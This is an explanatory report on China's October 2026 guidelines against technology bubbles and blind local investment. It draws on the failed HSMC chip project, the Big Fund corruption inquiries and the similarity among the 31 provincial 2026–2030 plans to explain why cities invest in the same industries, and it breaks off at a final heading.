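# China's October 2026 measures against technology investment bubbles and reckless official investment

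## What the October 2026 guidelines are, and why local officials invest alike

On 9 October 2026 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, published the "Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces" (关于发展新质生产力的意见), which English-language reports call guidelines. "New quality productive forces" is Xi Jinping's 2023 term for growth that comes from technology and productivity, and nearly all of the document is a plan to promote it. According to Xinhua's English summary, *China issues guidelines on developing new quality productive forces* (2026), the document contains 19 measures in five areas, from basic research to worker training. Warnings to officials take up only one paragraph, in the closing part of the full Chinese text, Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026). The leadership tells officials to avoid bubbles and blind investment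 (盲目投资), which means investment without regard to demand, local conditions or ability to pay. It also forbids them to abuse policies in the name of new quality productive forces, and promises to hold people responsible when blind investment causes major losses. These warnings made the headline of Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026).

The warnings concern a familiar pattern in which Beijing names a promising industry and many cities use public money to build for it at the same time. Foolish or corrupt officials make this worse, but it can happen without them because of how Beijing gives instructions and rewards people for following them.

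### An instruction to officials

The Party and the State Council steer the country largely through written directives, which local governments then interpret and carry out (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*). A 2012 regulation lists fifteen types of official document, including "opinions", which set out views on an important problem and ways of handling it (Chinese text in US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*). Party and government bodies of equal rank may jointly issue a document on work that concerns them both. A version they release to the public has the same force as the internal original.

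The National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee passes laws through a fixed procedure, and they apply to everyone. A policy document instead gets its force from the chain of command, according to *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025), a study of 3.7 million Chinese policy documents and government work reports. Superiors can issue one quickly, aim it at a single sector and revise it later. Subordinates comply because officials above them in the same hierarchy decide their careers.

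Fan Ying (樊英, 2024), in *论党政机关联合制定文件的司法适用*, examined 1,322 Chinese court judgments that mentioned documents issued jointly by Party and government bodies at any level, and found none that rested directly on such a document. Judges used the documents only in their reasoning, usually alongside an ordinary government rule. In 135 of the cases, a litigant asked for a review of a joint document's legality, and the courts treated this as outside their remit. A company that went bankrupt in a glut therefore probably could not sue a mayor under the October guidelines.

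Such documents can still reshape a market. In 2021 the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council issued joint opinions on homework and private tutoring, which left tutoring schools unable to deliver courses they had already sold. Fan cites a Shaanxi court that handled several of the resulting lawsuits and treated the policy as a change of circumstances that had made the contracts impossible to carry out.

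The October guidelines address "all regions and relevant departments" and leading officials at every level, but not companies or private investors. How strictly they bind even those officials is a matter of degree. Patel (2026), in a *Q&A* on Chinese climate policy for the news site Carbon Brief, describes opinions as not strictly binding: they set a direction but leave room for discretion, and their weight depends on who issued them. Patel contrasts two documents from April 2026. The leadership published opinions on energy saving and, a day later, binding measures with 14 indicators. A province that misses any of the five main indicators is rated "unsatisfactory". The October guidelines have no such scorecard, but they carry the names of the country's two highest bodies.

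### How a city backs an industry

Local governments in China compete for companies, which officials call investment attraction (招商引资). They also write most of the country's industrial policy. In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (2025), Fang, Li and Lu used language models to sort about 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022, and found some 770,000 that dealt with industrial policy. The central government issued 13 percent of these, provinces 45 percent and cities 39 percent. Cities rely more on spending than the central government does. Fiscal subsidies appear in 48 percent of city documents and 25 percent of central ones, and infrastructure appears in 23 percent of city documents and 11 percent of central ones. The central government relies more on rules about who may enter a market.

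Suppose a city wants a factory that makes parts for robots. Land is the obvious first offer, because the state owns urban land in China and local governments sell the right to use it. The city can sell the rights to a plot far below the market price and add roads, power lines and perhaps a finished factory shell. It then promises to refund part of the company's tax for the first few years, out of the city's share of that tax. It also offers cash subsidies towards machinery, rent, wages or interest. Fang and colleagues found that poorer cities rely more on land because they cannot afford the more expensive tools.

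Besides giving things away, the city can invest. A government investment fund, set up by the city with public money, buys a stake in the company, often alongside private investors. The city shares in the profit if the company does well and loses its investment if the company fails. Larger sums can come from a local government financing vehicle, a company owned by the local government that borrows and invests on its behalf. The vehicle takes out a bank loan and either builds the factory and leases it to the company or lends the company the money. The debt appears in the vehicle's accounts and not in the city's budget, though banks have commonly assumed that the city would step in if the vehicle could not pay. A state-owned firm may also join as a shareholder, a guarantor or the first customer. Each backer's involvement reassures the next, and the founders can end up risking rather little of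 their own money.

Local governments can borrow more than their annual revenue for a single project. China Policy's *practising a correct view of political performance*, a briefing on the Party's standards for officials, cites a case from the Party journal *Qiushi* in which a county with annual revenue of 300 to 400 million yuan borrowed more than 700 million yuan to launch an industrial park. The park later made serious losses.

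According to Fang and colleagues, cities use cheap land, subsidies and funds mostly when an industry is new to them, and later turn to research, skills and clusters of suppliers. So they push hardest for new factories when nobody knows how big the market will be. Industries with policy support attract clearly more new firms, but the link between that support and productivity is mixed.

### What a mayor gains, and who pays later

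The Party's Organisation Department manages the appointment, promotion and demotion of officials at every level. It long judged them largely by local GDP growth, which, as China Policy notes, encouraged investment and debt. The criteria have widened since 2012, and a 2026 campaign on the "correct view of political achievements" (正确政绩观) continues that shift. But growth still matters. Luo and colleagues found that it predicted promotion throughout 2004–2020, though notably less towards the end.

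A big factory raises that figure substantially, even before it sells anything, because construction spending counts towards GDP in the year it happens. The factory later brings in tax revenue too. China collects value-added tax mainly where companies make goods, and local governments keep a share, so a city gains more from hosting a factory than from having residents who buy its products.

The costs take longer to show. A mayor's term is officially five years but often shorter, because the Party moves officials between cities. That is enough time to sign a deal and open a plant. But the loans may run for ten years, and nobody can tell whether the market will absorb the output until other cities' plants have opened too. By then the mayor may have a better post elsewhere, leaving the successor, the banks and local taxpayers with the debt. Fang and colleagues found that a city is less likely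 to keep the previous year's target industries when its leader changes, and that new leaders tend to bring along industries they backed in their last city. Luo and colleagues found that local policies of all kinds spread to other places 41.6 percent more slowly after the official who started them leaves.

The important change that led mayors to build the same things came in 2013, soon after Xi took power. Luo and colleagues found that before then, officials were more likely to be promoted if they launched policies that other cities later adopted. After 2013 that advantage disappeared, and officials who complied early with central policy were more likely to be promoted instead. An official one standard deviation above the average for compliance (ahead of roughly five colleagues in six) has since had a 7.8 percent higher chance of promotion. Fang and colleagues found hardly any connection between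 the industries that central and city governments targeted before 2013, and a clear one afterwards. Cities follow higher levels of government most closely where many cities compete within one province, and where their leaders lack personal ties to the officials above them.

Rivalry between mayors would not by itself make cities invest alike, and if anything it makes them slightly less alike. Luo and colleagues found that officials who compete for the same posts adopt fewer of each other's policies, presumably because a borrowed success adds to a rival's record. Following Beijing does not have this drawback, so the similarity between cities probably owes more to a common signal from above than to mayors copying their neighbours. However, Fang and colleagues also find that cities imitate pioneering cities, and that this often fails.

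It would be wrong to conclude that local investment is blind as a rule. Cities tend to favour industries in which they already have some relative strength, and richer cities are better at this. The trouble is greater with industries that the centre promotes. These fit local conditions less well, by Luo and colleagues' measures of supply chains and past private investment, and the policies behind them do less for industrial growth. (Both studies rest mostly on correlations. The policies that Luo and colleagues trace are ones that cities carried out between 2004 and 2020, and the documents that Fang and colleagues sorted end in 2022.)

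The October guidelines contain a warning against investment rushes, but they are also the kind of central signal that ambitious officials have learned to follow.

### Ten cities and one market

Decisions that suit each city can add up to a bad result for the country. In a hypothetical case, ten cities each build a plant that can make 100 units, but national demand is 400 units. If orders spread evenly, each plant makes 40 units, so the utilisation rate (the share of installed capacity in use) is 40 percent.

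Each plant in this example costs 100 million yuan. The city contributes 10 million through cheap land and subsidies, and banks and outside investors put in the other 90 million. Over the plant's life, each unit sold brings in 1.5 million yuan beyond running costs. Of that, 0.5 million goes to the city as tax and other local income, and 1 million goes to the banks and investors.

| | Four cities build | Ten cities build |
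|---|---|---|
| Units each plant sells | 100 | 40 |
| Utilisation rate | 100% | 40% |
| Net gain for each city | 40 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Net gain for lenders and investors, per plant | 10 million yuan | −50 million yuan |
| Net gain for the whole country | 200 million yuan | −400 million yuan |

When nine plants already exist, a tenth city gets nothing if it stays out, but if it builds, it sells 40 units and comes out 10 million yuan ahead. Those sales come from the other nine plants, which drop from about 44 units each to 40, so the country has spent another 100 million yuan and sells no more than before. Stopping at nine would not solve the problem, because nine plants have more than twice the capacity the market needs. With these numbers, the country as a whole starts to lose money at the seventh plant, but even a nineteenth city would come out slightly ahead by building.

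The result depends on who bears the loss. If the 90 million yuan is a loan to the city's own financing vehicle and the city has to cover the shortfall, the city's gain of 10 million becomes a loss of 40 million. A mayor who expects to have left the job by then may build anyway.

The example also understates the problem by keeping the price fixed. Companies with idle machines cut prices to win orders, because any sale above running costs helps to pay the loan, and cities may add subsidies to keep their own plants open. Officials call this involution (内卷), competition so intense that firms cut prices and duplicate investment without gain. The underlying cause is overcapacity, meaning capacity well above what buyers will take at a price that covers costs. The definition includes price because the ten plants could perhaps sell all 1,000 units if they sold them cheaply enough. Low utilisation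 is a symptom of overcapacity but does not prove it, since a new plant needs time to reach full output. It is also hard to tell in advance which investments are blind, because the ten mayors would look farsighted if demand grew to 1,000 units within a few years.

The guidelines do not define "bubble", and the word can refer to several different problems. The ten cities have a capacity glut, meaning that their plants work but there are too few buyers for what they make. A failed project is one whose plant never starts running, because the technology does not work or the money runs out. It wastes the 100 million yuan but adds nothing to supply, so it can happen even in an industry with a shortage. In a share-price bubble, investors pay more for a company than any plausible profit could justify. When the price falls, shareholders lose money, perhaps including government investment funds, but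 factories can keep running at full capacity throughout.

These differences affect how easily a promise to hold people responsible can be kept. Investigators can usually trace a failed project to the official who approved it, but no mayor sets a share price. In the ten-city glut, it is much less clear whom to blame, because every approval made sense for the city that gave it.

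## Failed chip projects and the first warnings to officials, 2014–2022

Chinese cities had already had a similar rush into computer chips, which mostly produced failed projects rather than a glut. China supplied only 15.7 percent of its own chip demand in 2019, according to an estimate in *Beijing to Inexperienced Companies* (2020), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, so a working plant would probably have found buyers. Many of the new ventures lacked both people who knew how to make chips and the money their private partners had promised.

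### A national plan and about fifty local projects

In June 2014 the State Council issued a plan to build up the whole chip industry, from design to materials, because the country depended so heavily on imports. Ito (2022), in a University of Tokyo working paper on how China finances its chipmakers, lists the main tools: a high-level steering group, easier credit, tax breaks and a national investment fund. The plan also promised support for local governments that set up chip funds of their own, so in this case Beijing asked for the imitation. The targets then rose. A 2015 roadmap aimed for domestic chips to meet 49 percent of demand by 2020, and a 2018 revision made that 58 percent, although it put the actual share in 2016 at only 33 percent. (These figures evidently rest on a more generous way of counting than the 15.7 percent.)

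The national fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, is commonly called the Big Fund. The finance ministry and an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank set it up in 2014 with backing from state companies, including some outside the chip industry, such as China Tobacco, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal*. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase and 204.1 billion in its second, in 2019. Local governments, including Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Hubei, set up their own chip funds totalling more than 300 billion yuan, the South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductors* reported in 2021.

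Caixin counted about 50 large chip projects across the country at the end of 2019, with an average size of 30 billion yuan and a total of 1.7 trillion. Its English article says the companies "took in" this money, but Jo's *Over 50 Major Semiconductor Projects Underway as of Last Month*, a Korean report on the same count, gives it as the total scale of the projects. Jo's version is much more plausible, because 1.7 trillion yuan is over two and a half times what the Big Fund's two phases and the local funds had raised together. The projects were spread from rich coastal provinces such as Jiangsu and Guangdong to Gansu in the poor northwest.

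Caixin blamed the failures partly on local governments that had little money and underestimated how hard it would be to raise the rest of the funding from private investors. Officials' short terms made the problem worse, because successors sometimes avoided plants their predecessors had left unfinished.

### Wuhan Hongxin

The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC). 36Kr, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported its story in January 2021. The article has since disappeared, but two English versions survive, Gan's *Out of bargaining chips* and Boyd's *Billion Dollar Heist*. The project began with a man who called himself Cao Shan and travelled around China looking for a local government to back a chip plant. He claimed to be a vice-president of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker. His real name was Bao Enbao, he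 had only a primary school education, and Cao Shan was the name of his family's driver. He failed to win backing in Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu or Nanjing.

Cao then met Long Wei, who arranged the relationship with Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan. Long brought in Li Xueyan, who had sold alcohol and traditional medicine and opened a restaurant, and who later chaired HSMC. On 12 November 2017 Cao registered a firm in Beijing, which founded HSMC with the district government four days later. The district put up 200 million yuan for 10% of the shares. The promoters promised 1.8 billion yuan for the other 90% but never paid it.

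HSMC's plan called for 128 billion yuan, with 52 billion for a first stage and 76 billion for a second, according to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021). The company planned to make logic chips, the kind that do the computing in a phone, on 14-nanometre and 7-nanometre production lines. A smaller number means a more advanced process, and 14 nanometres was the most advanced that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, could produce at the time. Local authorities expected 50,000 jobs and output worth 60 billion yuan a year, and Hubei province listed HSMC among its key projects.

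Dongxihu was keen partly because another Wuhan district, across the Yangtze, had attracted Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a memory-chip maker that went on to succeed. The city was also building a cybersecurity park in Dongxihu and wanted a flagship company for it, according to NPR's *A Cautionary Tale For China's Ambitious Chipmakers*. One investor told 36Kr that when local governments see everyone else making chips, they ask why they cannot do the same rather than conclude that the market is overheated.

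Accounts differ on how much the district paid. According to Gan's version of the 36Kr report, it put in a further 8 billion yuan in two instalments, in January and March 2019. In Boyd's translation, 6.5 billion had arrived by January, and about 1.5 billion a month followed from March. That pace cannot have lasted, because it would have brought in over 20 billion by December, and Wuhan's planning commission recorded only 15.3 billion from all sources by the end of 2019. So the district probably lost at least 8 billion yuan, about forty times its original stake. The 15.3 billion figure is also open to doubt, because Gu Wenjun, an analyst at the Shanghai research firm ICwise, told TechNode (2020) that HSMC did not seem to have received as much as it claimed.

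The venture looked real for a while. In the summer of 2019 HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had led research at TSMC, and more than a hundred engineers followed, some of them for double their old pay. Because of Chiang's reputation, the Dutch company ASML agreed to sell HSMC a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. HSMC held a ceremony in December 2019 when the machine arrived. The district government later described it as the only machine in China that could make 7-nanometre chips, but Caixin found that SMIC had about ten like it. A month after the ceremony, without Chiang's knowledge, HSMC pledged the unused machine to a local bank as collateral for a loan of about 580 million yuan.

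The engineers discovered that the factory ceiling was too low to get the machine in. Cao had copied the drawings from another company's old plant and hired a builder, Torch, that had never built a chip factory. The promoters had less reason to care about this because construction itself brought in cash, through subsidies and the large deposits that contractors pay to win the job. Torch guaranteed a bank loan for HSMC and passed on 435 million yuan of it in May 2019. HSMC also paid for "technology licensing" from a training firm run by Li's brother. 36Kr estimated that HSMC should still have had 12.4 billion yuan in the bank in mid-2020. It had a little over 10 million, and the reporters could explain only a small part of the difference.

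HSMC's site had been in trouble since November 2019, when a court froze land meant for the second stage because a contractor was owed money. In January 2020 unpaid construction workers stormed the district government's offices. Chiang resigned in June. On 30 July the district admitted in a half-yearly economic report that the project had a huge funding gap and could stall at any time, then deleted the report after the press noticed it. Of the 128 billion yuan, 112.3 billion had never arrived. HSMC could not ask the central government for help because it had not finished the land and environmental paperwork for the second stage.

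A company owned by the district took over all the shares in November 2020 and tried to find new investors. In February 2021 HSMC, which never made a chip, told its remaining staff of about 240 to resign and said it had no plan to restart. The 128 billion yuan was the planned investment, and most of that money never existed, but some accounts treat the full amount as the loss. Peng wrote in *Have HSMC's hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?* that it had "vanished", and NPR gave it as the company's debt.

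The same confusion affects estimates for the whole industry. Tom's Hardware's *Zombie fabs plague China's chipmaking ambitions* (a "fab" is a chip factory) lists about a dozen failed projects and says they cost investors between $50 billion and $100 billion. But it counts $19 billion for HSMC, which received about $2.4 billion at most. The failures probably cost far less than the estimate, though nobody seems to have calculated the total.

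Like HSMC, other chip projects received public money first and then failed to raise the private money that was supposed to follow. Tacoma, in Nanjing, raised 250 million yuan of the 2.5 billion it had promised and went bankrupt in July 2020, leaving two unfinished buildings. According to NPR, HSMC, Tacoma and a third company, Dehuai, all received state funds on condition that they match them, and none did. The governments evidently paid before the companies had raised their share. A plant in Chengdu failed for a more ordinary reason. Its American owner, the established chipmaker GlobalFoundries, changed its strategy in 2018, and the building stood empty until a Shanghai company announced in 2023 that it would take it over.

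### The NDRC's promise of October 2020

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, responded while HSMC was still collapsing. At a press conference on 20 October 2020, a reporter asked how China could develop its chip industry without a herd mentality and phony projects. According to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, NDRC spokeswoman Meng Wei replied that companies with no experience, technology or talent had entered the industry, and that some regions "blindly establish projects" without understanding it. She said the NDRC would steer chipmaking towards fewer companies and places, and give banks and investment funds earlier warnings about risky projects.

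Meng also promised to "report and hold accountable" those who cause major losses or trigger major risks, on the principle that "those who support something are those who are responsible" (谁支持、谁负责). "Report" here apparently meant public censure. A *Beijing News* commentary, published in English by China Daily as *Chip projects should bear greater accountability* (2020), took the word to mean that the government would publish the details of failed projects. Days later, a Caixin editorial, *To Build China Into a Microchip Powerhouse, Pop the Policy Bubble* (2020), argued that the underlying problem was the relationship between government and the market.

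The October 2026 guidelines repeat much of what Meng said in 2020, including the complaint about blind investment and the threshold of major losses. They carry far more authority, because Meng was answering a question about one industry on behalf of one agency. But the 2020 version was tougher in that it covered major risks as well as losses that had already happened, and it made support for a project sufficient grounds for blame. The 2026 wording also requires a judgment that the investment was blind.

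There is little sign that any official lost a job under the 2020 principle. None of the detailed accounts of HSMC names an official who was punished for approving or funding it, but these accounts date from 2020 and early 2021, and discipline cases can take years. A veteran investor told 36Kr that such cases are rare because so many parties are involved in a chip plant that it is hard to say who caused the failure, and because a local government that discovers fraud usually absorbs the loss and stops talking about it. The deletion of Dongxihu's report fits that pattern.

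The promoters did not obviously fare worse. By early 2021 Li had lost her post, Cao and the others had disappeared from view, and 36Kr heard that Cao was still running a dozen other chip projects. One was probably Quanxin, another advanced chip venture, which Cao headed in Jinan. It suspended operations in 2021 without having ordered any equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that anti-corruption authorities arrested executives of Dehuai in 2021, but its account of when and where Dehuai started conflicts with NPR's. The executives it describes ran the company but had not approved the public money.

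### Tsinghua Unigroup and the Big Fund inquiries

The most severe known punishment from these years went to Zhao Weiguo, the chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate majority-owned by Tsinghua University in Beijing. He also invested in it through his own firm. Unlike HSMC, Unigroup had real products and engineers, but it was also heavily in debt. Its assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019, according to Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025), largely because it borrowed to buy other companies. Some of these companies made chips, but others were in unrelated businesses. The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence* mentions unprofitable ventures in real estate and online gambling.

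Unigroup ran out of cash in late 2020. Tom's Hardware's *Former chairman of China's chipmaking champion gets suspended death sentence* reports a default of $198 million and NPR's article reports nearly $2.5 billion, probably because they count different bonds. The law firm White & Case worked on the restructuring of $2 billion in bonds that Unigroup had guaranteed, and Freshfields (2026) worked on another $449.2 million. Together these come to about $2.45 billion, close to NPR's figure. Unigroup's total debts exceeded 200 billion yuan.

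A Beijing court approved a rescue plan in January 2022. Creditors received $8.94 billion in cash and exchanged other debts for shares, the South China Morning Post reported. The plan kept the chip businesses running under new owners. Holders of the $449.2 million in bonds that had been due in 2020 waited much longer, until 27 February 2026, for their restructuring to take effect.

In May 2025 a court in Jilin province gave Zhao a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which normally becomes life in prison. It found that between 2018 and 2021 he had embezzled more than 470 million yuan in state assets, steered business to relatives and friends, and harmed a listed company. *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement* (Cui, 2025) reports that in one scheme Zhao arranged for an associate's company to buy property below its value. Caixin (2025) puts the losses from his crimes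 at over 1.4 billion yuan, less than 1 percent of what Unigroup owed. The rest of the debt came from legal decisions that lenders and the state had been willing to finance.

Several executives linked to the Big Fund, which had invested in Unigroup, came under investigation in 2022. On 30 July the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI), the Party body that investigates and punishes members, announced an inquiry into Ding Wenwu, the fund's former president. Two weeks earlier Lu Jun, another former head, had come under investigation, and Caixin reported an inquiry into a third executive, Yang Zhengfan. TechNode (2022) also lists Wang Wenzhong, a partner at an affiliated fund in Shenzhen, among those investigated. An official from the industry ministry replaced Ding in March 2023, according to Caixin's *China's Scandal-Plagued Semiconductor 'Big Fund' Gets New Chief* (2023).

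These cases were still under investigation, and the authorities gave few details. When they announced Ding's case, they cited "serious violations of discipline and laws", a phrase that usually means corruption, and did not fault the fund for choosing bad investments. The well-documented punishments in the chip industry were therefore for theft or suspected corruption. Chinese law already covered both before the NDRC said that a project's supporters would be held responsible for it.

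### The companies that survived

The same spending also helped build viable companies, including SMIC and YMTC, which the Big Fund's first phase backed. Tom's Hardware calls the overall push largely successful, even in an article that mostly lists failures. China can now make logic chips at around 7 nanometres and is competitive in both main kinds of memory: flash storage, made by YMTC, and working memory, made by ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). The research firm TrendForce counted 44 chip factories in early 2024, of which only seven were inactive.

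Some academic evidence also supports the policy. In *National Industrial Investment Fund and Enterprise Value*, Luo, Song and Xie compared chip companies before and after the Big Fund invested in them with companies it had not backed at that point. They found that the fund's investment significantly raised a company's value by easing access to finance and giving other investors confidence. This support is limited, because the fund presumably chose companies with good prospects, and investors may pay more for a company simply because they expect the state to keep it alive. National results up to 2019 were mixed. Chip output nearly doubled in the fund's first five years, but demand grew almost as fast, so the domestic share of the market rose only from 15.1 percent to 15.7 percent.

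A common defence is that the policy works through such failures. Hutcheson argues in *China's Semiconductor industry in failure phase* that Beijing typically does not pick winners, but instead puts more money into a market than it can absorb, creating thousands of competitors, most of which fail. Hutcheson does not see the closure of nearly 11,000 Chinese chip companies in 2023 as a sign that the industry is in trouble. Investors in China made similar points about HSMC. One compared the company to a dead whale that would feed others with its engineers and equipment, and its staff did find new jobs quickly.

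The argument is reasonable for companies that make a product and lose to a better rival, but it does not cover HSMC or Tacoma, which never made a chip. SMIC's success does not show that China needed fifty projects either, because SMIC dates from an earlier push around 2000. YMTC is better evidence for the defenders. The debt-fuelled expansion of its parent, Unigroup, ended in default but also paid for one of China's most important chipmakers. A strict rule that supporters answer for losses could also have deterred officials from backing YMTC, which was an expensive gamble on a difficult technology in its early years.

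HSMC was much easier to avoid. Officials in Dongxihu could have asked TSMC whether it had a vice-president called Cao Shan, which required no forecast of the chip market.

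## The "new quality productive forces" slogan and the rush it set off, 2023–2025

The slogan "new quality productive forces" could cover almost any advanced technology, whereas the 2014 chip plan concerned a single industry. Xi first used the phrase in September 2023, while touring Heilongjiang, a province in China's declining industrial northeast. In January 2024 he told the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, that the core sign of these forces was a large rise in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. That definition did not mention any industry, but local officials turned it into a list of industries. By the end of 2025, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that provinces and major cities had prioritised AI, humanoid robots and the "low-altitude economy", meaning commercial flight below about 1,000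 metres, mostly by drones.

### The warnings of March 2024 and July 2025

The slogan was barely six months old when Xi warned against overdoing it. On 5 March 2024, Premier Li Qiang listed new quality productive forces first among the government's tasks for the year. That afternoon, legislators from Jiangsu, a rich manufacturing province, briefed Xi on topics including solar panels, an industry already deep in a price war. Xi then told them that there should be no "mad scramble", no bubbles and no single model for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Xi highlights developing new quality productive forces according to local conditions* (2024). He said localities should pick new industries selectively, to suit their resources, existing industry and research.

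Translations of the warning differ, and the difference matters for the October 2026 guidelines. Chen (2024), in the South China Morning Post, says Xi opposed "irrational, blind investments". Xinhua's English version does not include that phrase, and China Daily's *Xi's key words during two sessions* uses "a headlong rush into projects". Xi clearly warned of a rush and of bubbles in 2024, but he may not have used the official term "blind investment".

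Xi also gave the Jiangsu officials reasons to hurry. He told them to seize opportunities, prepare for the industries of the future and make the province a major centre of new quality productive forces. An official who wanted to build could quote most of the speech in support. The warning included no investment limit or penalty.

At a national conference on cities in July 2025, Xi complained that new projects were always in AI, computing power or new-energy vehicles (mostly electric cars). "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). In the speech, later published by the Party journal Qiushi (2026), he told cities to develop along different lines and avoid "homogeneous competition", but he also asked them to plan for future industries and keep making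 breakthroughs in new quality productive forces.

### The drive against involution

Between those two speeches, the leadership began to treat duplicated investment as a problem for the whole economy. At its annual economic conference in December 2024, it acknowledged weak domestic demand and struggling companies, as Xinhua reported. It also ordered a clean-up of "involution-style" competition, aimed at local governments as well as companies. A year later, according to Caixin's *China Unveils More Nuanced Economic Plan for 2026* (2025), it spoke of a contradiction between strong supply and weak demand, which is close to admitting overcapacity.

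The leadership tied this drive to an older project, the "unified national market", in which a company from any province could sell and bid for contracts on the same terms everywhere in China. Cities have often shielded the companies they attracted from outside rivals. Fang and colleagues examined whether this protection was linked to the similarity of local policies. For each city and year, they recorded which industries the government supported and measured how closely the list matched those of other cities in the same province. The lists became more alike over time. Using tax invoices for 16.1 billion transactions between 2014 and 2018, they also found that cities with lists like their neighbours' did more of their trade inside their own borders. This could be because of protection, or because cities that make the same goods have less to sell each other.

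Both campaigns asked local governments to give up some of the ways they attract investment. Regulations in force since August 2024 forbid them from giving particular companies tax breaks or selective subsidies unless national law or the State Council allows it. In July 2025 a Party commission chaired by Xi called for tighter rules and more disclosure on how local governments attract investment, and for outdated capacity to leave the market. A city trying to attract a maker of robot parts could still build it a road, but was no longer supposed to refund its taxes as a special favour or keep its factory open after it had lost out to a better one.

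China's cabinet promised to curb irrational competition among electric-car makers and to have them pay suppliers within 60 days, according to Particle.news' *Xi Jinping Orders Discipline in EV and AI Expansion*.

However, ministries kept setting growth targets for industries with too much capacity. *New industry workplans + "Made in China" + Energy storage*, a briefing by MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, covers work plans that the industry ministry and other departments issued for eight industries in 2025 and 2026. The plans set growth targets of 3.5 to 6 percent a year for whole industries and 20 percent for sales of new-energy vehicles. Their measures against price wars and excess capacity were mostly vague. MERICS expected officials to pursue the growth targets more strongly than these measures. That seems right, because a superior can check a number much more easily than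 a promise of restraint.

The Central Committee's October 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan also sent a mixed signal. They made "steering the development of new quality productive forces" a key objective for 2026–2030, according to Xinhua's *China's new quality productive forces gather steam to turbocharge future growth* (2025). They also listed 11 emerging and future industries, including the low-altitude economy, fusion power and brain-computer interfaces for the first time. New-energy vehicles were left off the list for the first time, and MERICS thought this was because the industry no longer needed targeted help.

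In a People's Daily article in November, Vice Premier He Lifeng explained why Beijing would not tone the slogan down. He wrote that competition between major countries is in essence "competition in productive forces" (translated in Bishop, *He Lifeng on New Quality Productive Forces*, 2025). In the title, he told officials to adapt to local conditions, but an official who believes that the country's standing depends on these industries will find it hard to justify leaving them to another province. That December, the Caixin opinion article *Tailoring Growth to Local Conditions* (2025) described "according to local conditions" as a new directive. Xi had used the same words in Jiangsu 21 months earlier, presumably without much effect.

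### Thirty-one similar plans

By the end of May 2026, all 31 provincial-level governments had published plans for 2026–2030 based on the Party's recommendations. Three news organisations have counted what the plans have in common. China Briefing, a service for foreign investors, looked at industries; People's Daily, in *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026), at AI; and Carbon Brief at energy and electric cars.

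| Priority in the 2026–2030 plans | Provinces, out of 31 | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| AI, in some capacity | 31 | China Briefing |
| Hydrogen energy | 31 | China Briefing |
| Biomanufacturing | 29 | China Briefing |
| Developing chips | 28 | China Briefing |
| High-quality datasets for AI | 27 | People’s Daily |
| More or better computing infrastructure | 23 | People’s Daily |
| New-energy vehicles | more than 20 | Carbon Brief |
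| AI models and algorithms | 17 | People’s Daily |
| General-purpose AI models | 9 | People’s Daily |

China Briefing also found robots in all or almost all of the plans. CGTN (2026) reported only that "many" provinces were investing in the low-altitude economy. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears more than 1,400 times across the plans, an average of about 45 times per plan.

Some of this overlap is harmless. A province that wants its steelworks to use AI adds nothing to the supply of AI, and a smaller group of provinces mention AI mainly in that way. Provinces also choose different parts of the same industry. Jiangxi, for example, wants to make chip materials and package chips rather than manufacture the chips themselves. A few of the mentions are probably a formality, since naming an industry in a plan requires no spending and leaving out a national priority could look like disobedience.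 China Policy's *how major provinces are deploying AI, robotics and low-altitude economies in 2026*, which compares the largest provinces' plans for that year, reports that their approaches to AI diverged, while robotics and the low-altitude economy became standard.

The plans of 28 provinces to develop chips are harder to explain away, because a shortage of experienced engineers caused so many projects to fail over the previous decade. Some local goals are also specific. The Chongqing government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) aims to expand the city's core AI industry to more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, responded to the provincial plans by warning against "disorderly competition and blind expansion" in AI.

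The electric-car figure is rough evidence that provinces follow Beijing into an industry more readily than out of it. More than 20 provinces said they would keep developing the industry even though it had left the national list and the central government was trying to limit its overcapacity. That is reasonable for Shanghai and Chongqing, which already have large car factories, but it also fits a pattern that Fang and colleagues found in company registrations. New firms started to enter an industry about a year before a city published a policy to support it, presumably because they expected the policy. After a city issued a restrictive policy, entry took about two years to fall.

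The similarity among the 31 provincial plans may well spread to the plans of some 330 cities. In the same study, a city was about 42 percent more likely to target an industry in a year when its province also did, and about 24 percent more likely when the central government did. These increases are from a low base, since a city targets only 7 percent of industries in an average year. Cities may not adapt the plans much either, since Luo and colleagues found that after 2013 local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word.

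The slogan probably steered money that was already available for investment and gave officials political cover for spending it, but this evidence doesn't prove that it caused the rush. Both studies end before Xi coined the term, and nobody seems to have repeated their measurements since. AI would have attracted a lot of money anyway after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and American export controls gave China a separate reason to make chips. Total fixed-asset investment in China fell by 2.6 percent in the first eleven months of 2025, so there was no general investment boom.

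### What happened to cities that copied

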